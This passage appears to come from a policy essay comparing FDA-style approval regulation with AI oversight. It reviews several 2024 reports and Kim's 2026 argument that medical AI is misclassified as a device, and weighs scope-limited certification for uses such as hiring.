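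The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, published *Lessons from the FDA for AI* in 2024. The report emphasises that the FDA's power to keep products off the market gives companies a strong reason to cooperate and has produced knowledge about drugs. But the FDA has the same kind of power over AI devices, and Abulibdeh and colleagues found that only three of 1,357 had trials that focused on patient outcomes. A regulator that controls market entry gets only the evidence it demands, and the FDA demands far more for new drugs than for most devices.

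In their 2024 paper *An FDA for AI?*, Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined how approval regulation would apply to the most capable general models. Under approval regulation, a government licenses a product partly on the basis of required experiments. Carpenter and Ezell found that it would fit these models badly if lawmakers applied it in a simple way, because the product is hard to define, nobody knows enough about the possible harms to estimate their probability, the risks may spread from one system to another, and many organisations help to build and run each system. They thought that better testing and experience with other kinds of regulation could reduce some of these difficulties.

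*Certified Safe* (2024) is more hopeful about approval for the same models. It calls for "earnest consideration" of an approval regime and sets out steps that governments should seriously pursue before introducing one. Scope-limited certification would instead license a particular use of a model. A warehouse hiring program, for example, is easy to define, and the law already recognises the harm of discrimination. It remains a problem that a model developer, a software maker and an employer would all influence how the program ranks applicants. Article 25 is meant to solve this by making one of them responsible.

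### Whether AI belongs among medical devices at all

The most direct criticism of the method comes from inside medicine, where Kim (2026) argues in *Rebooting FDA Regulation of Medical AI* that treating AI as a medical device is a category error. Congress wrote the 1976 device law for physical objects, and the FDA extended it to software in the late 1980s. Kim compares this to classifying ways of peeling potatoes as kitchen appliances. Vincent Brannigan, an academic who testified to Congress in 1986, complained that FDA staff seemed to regard software as "some kind of new bedpan".

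Kim considers AI even less like a device than ordinary software is. Programmers design each part of ordinary software for a purpose, and a reviewer can inspect the code. A machine-learning model acquires its behaviour from data, and its structure reveals little about what it does, since the same type of neural network can recognise speech, images or particle collisions. Even models of identical design can perform very differently, as in one experiment Kim cites, where researchers retrained a language model several times, changing only the random starting values in its last layer, and its accuracy varied by tens of percentage points.

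Kim therefore considers a comparison of "technological characteristics", on which much of the 510(k) route depends, almost meaningless for AI. It also leads the FDA to underestimate risk. The agency has put 1.3% of AI devices in class III, compared with 22% of all devices it reviewed between 2016 and 2024. Software that uses deep learning to outline organs can fall into the same category as a viewer that adjusts an image's brightness. Kim also cites a review of 86 radiology programs, 70 of which were less accurate on data from outside their original sources. About half the programs lost five percentage points or less, but a few lost more than 20.

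Kim extends the argument to off-label use. A doctor can judge from a catheter's width and flow rate whether it will be safe in a different vein, because a physical device's structure shows what it can do. Doctors can't work out a drug's effect on a new condition from its structure, so they rely on trials. Kim classes AI with drugs, and suggests that the FDA's drug centre regulate it or, preferably in the long run, that the agency set up a new centre for medical AI. If AI must stay under device law, he would require each product to perform at least as well as its predicate on recent data that neither was trained on.

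Kim's evidence is strongest against the 510(k) route. But under device law the FDA sometimes demands the tests he wants, as it did for IDx-DR and for fracture detectors. Kim is right that the largest categories of AI product have no special controls written for AI, and the FDA could add them without reclassifying anything. He acknowledges that the drug centre would need new expertise and awkward exceptions for routine software updates.

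The category matters less than Kim suggests, because intended use allows the law to group very different things by what they are for. A drug-style trial would still test a product for a stated condition in stated patients. Kim's remedies therefore keep the central idea of scope-limited certification and replace comparison to older products with trials. Lawmakers could apply this approach in other sectors. Hiring, for example, has no chain of predicates going back to 1976, so they could require a statement of use and testing without creating an equivalent of the 510(k) pathway.

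Two of Kim's proposals would transfer badly. He would treat simple linear models, which add up a few weighted factors, like ordinary software because a reviewer can inspect the weights. But a hiring formula with five visible weights can still discriminate. A reviewer could see from the weights how much employment gaps count against an applicant, but not whether they predict job performance. Kim would also let the FDA refuse a 510(k) application when a product can do more than its maker's stated use. That would remove the temptation to use a triage program for diagnosis. But it could exclude almost every product built on a large language model, including UpDoc, whose fixed algorithm already keeps the model from choosing the dose.
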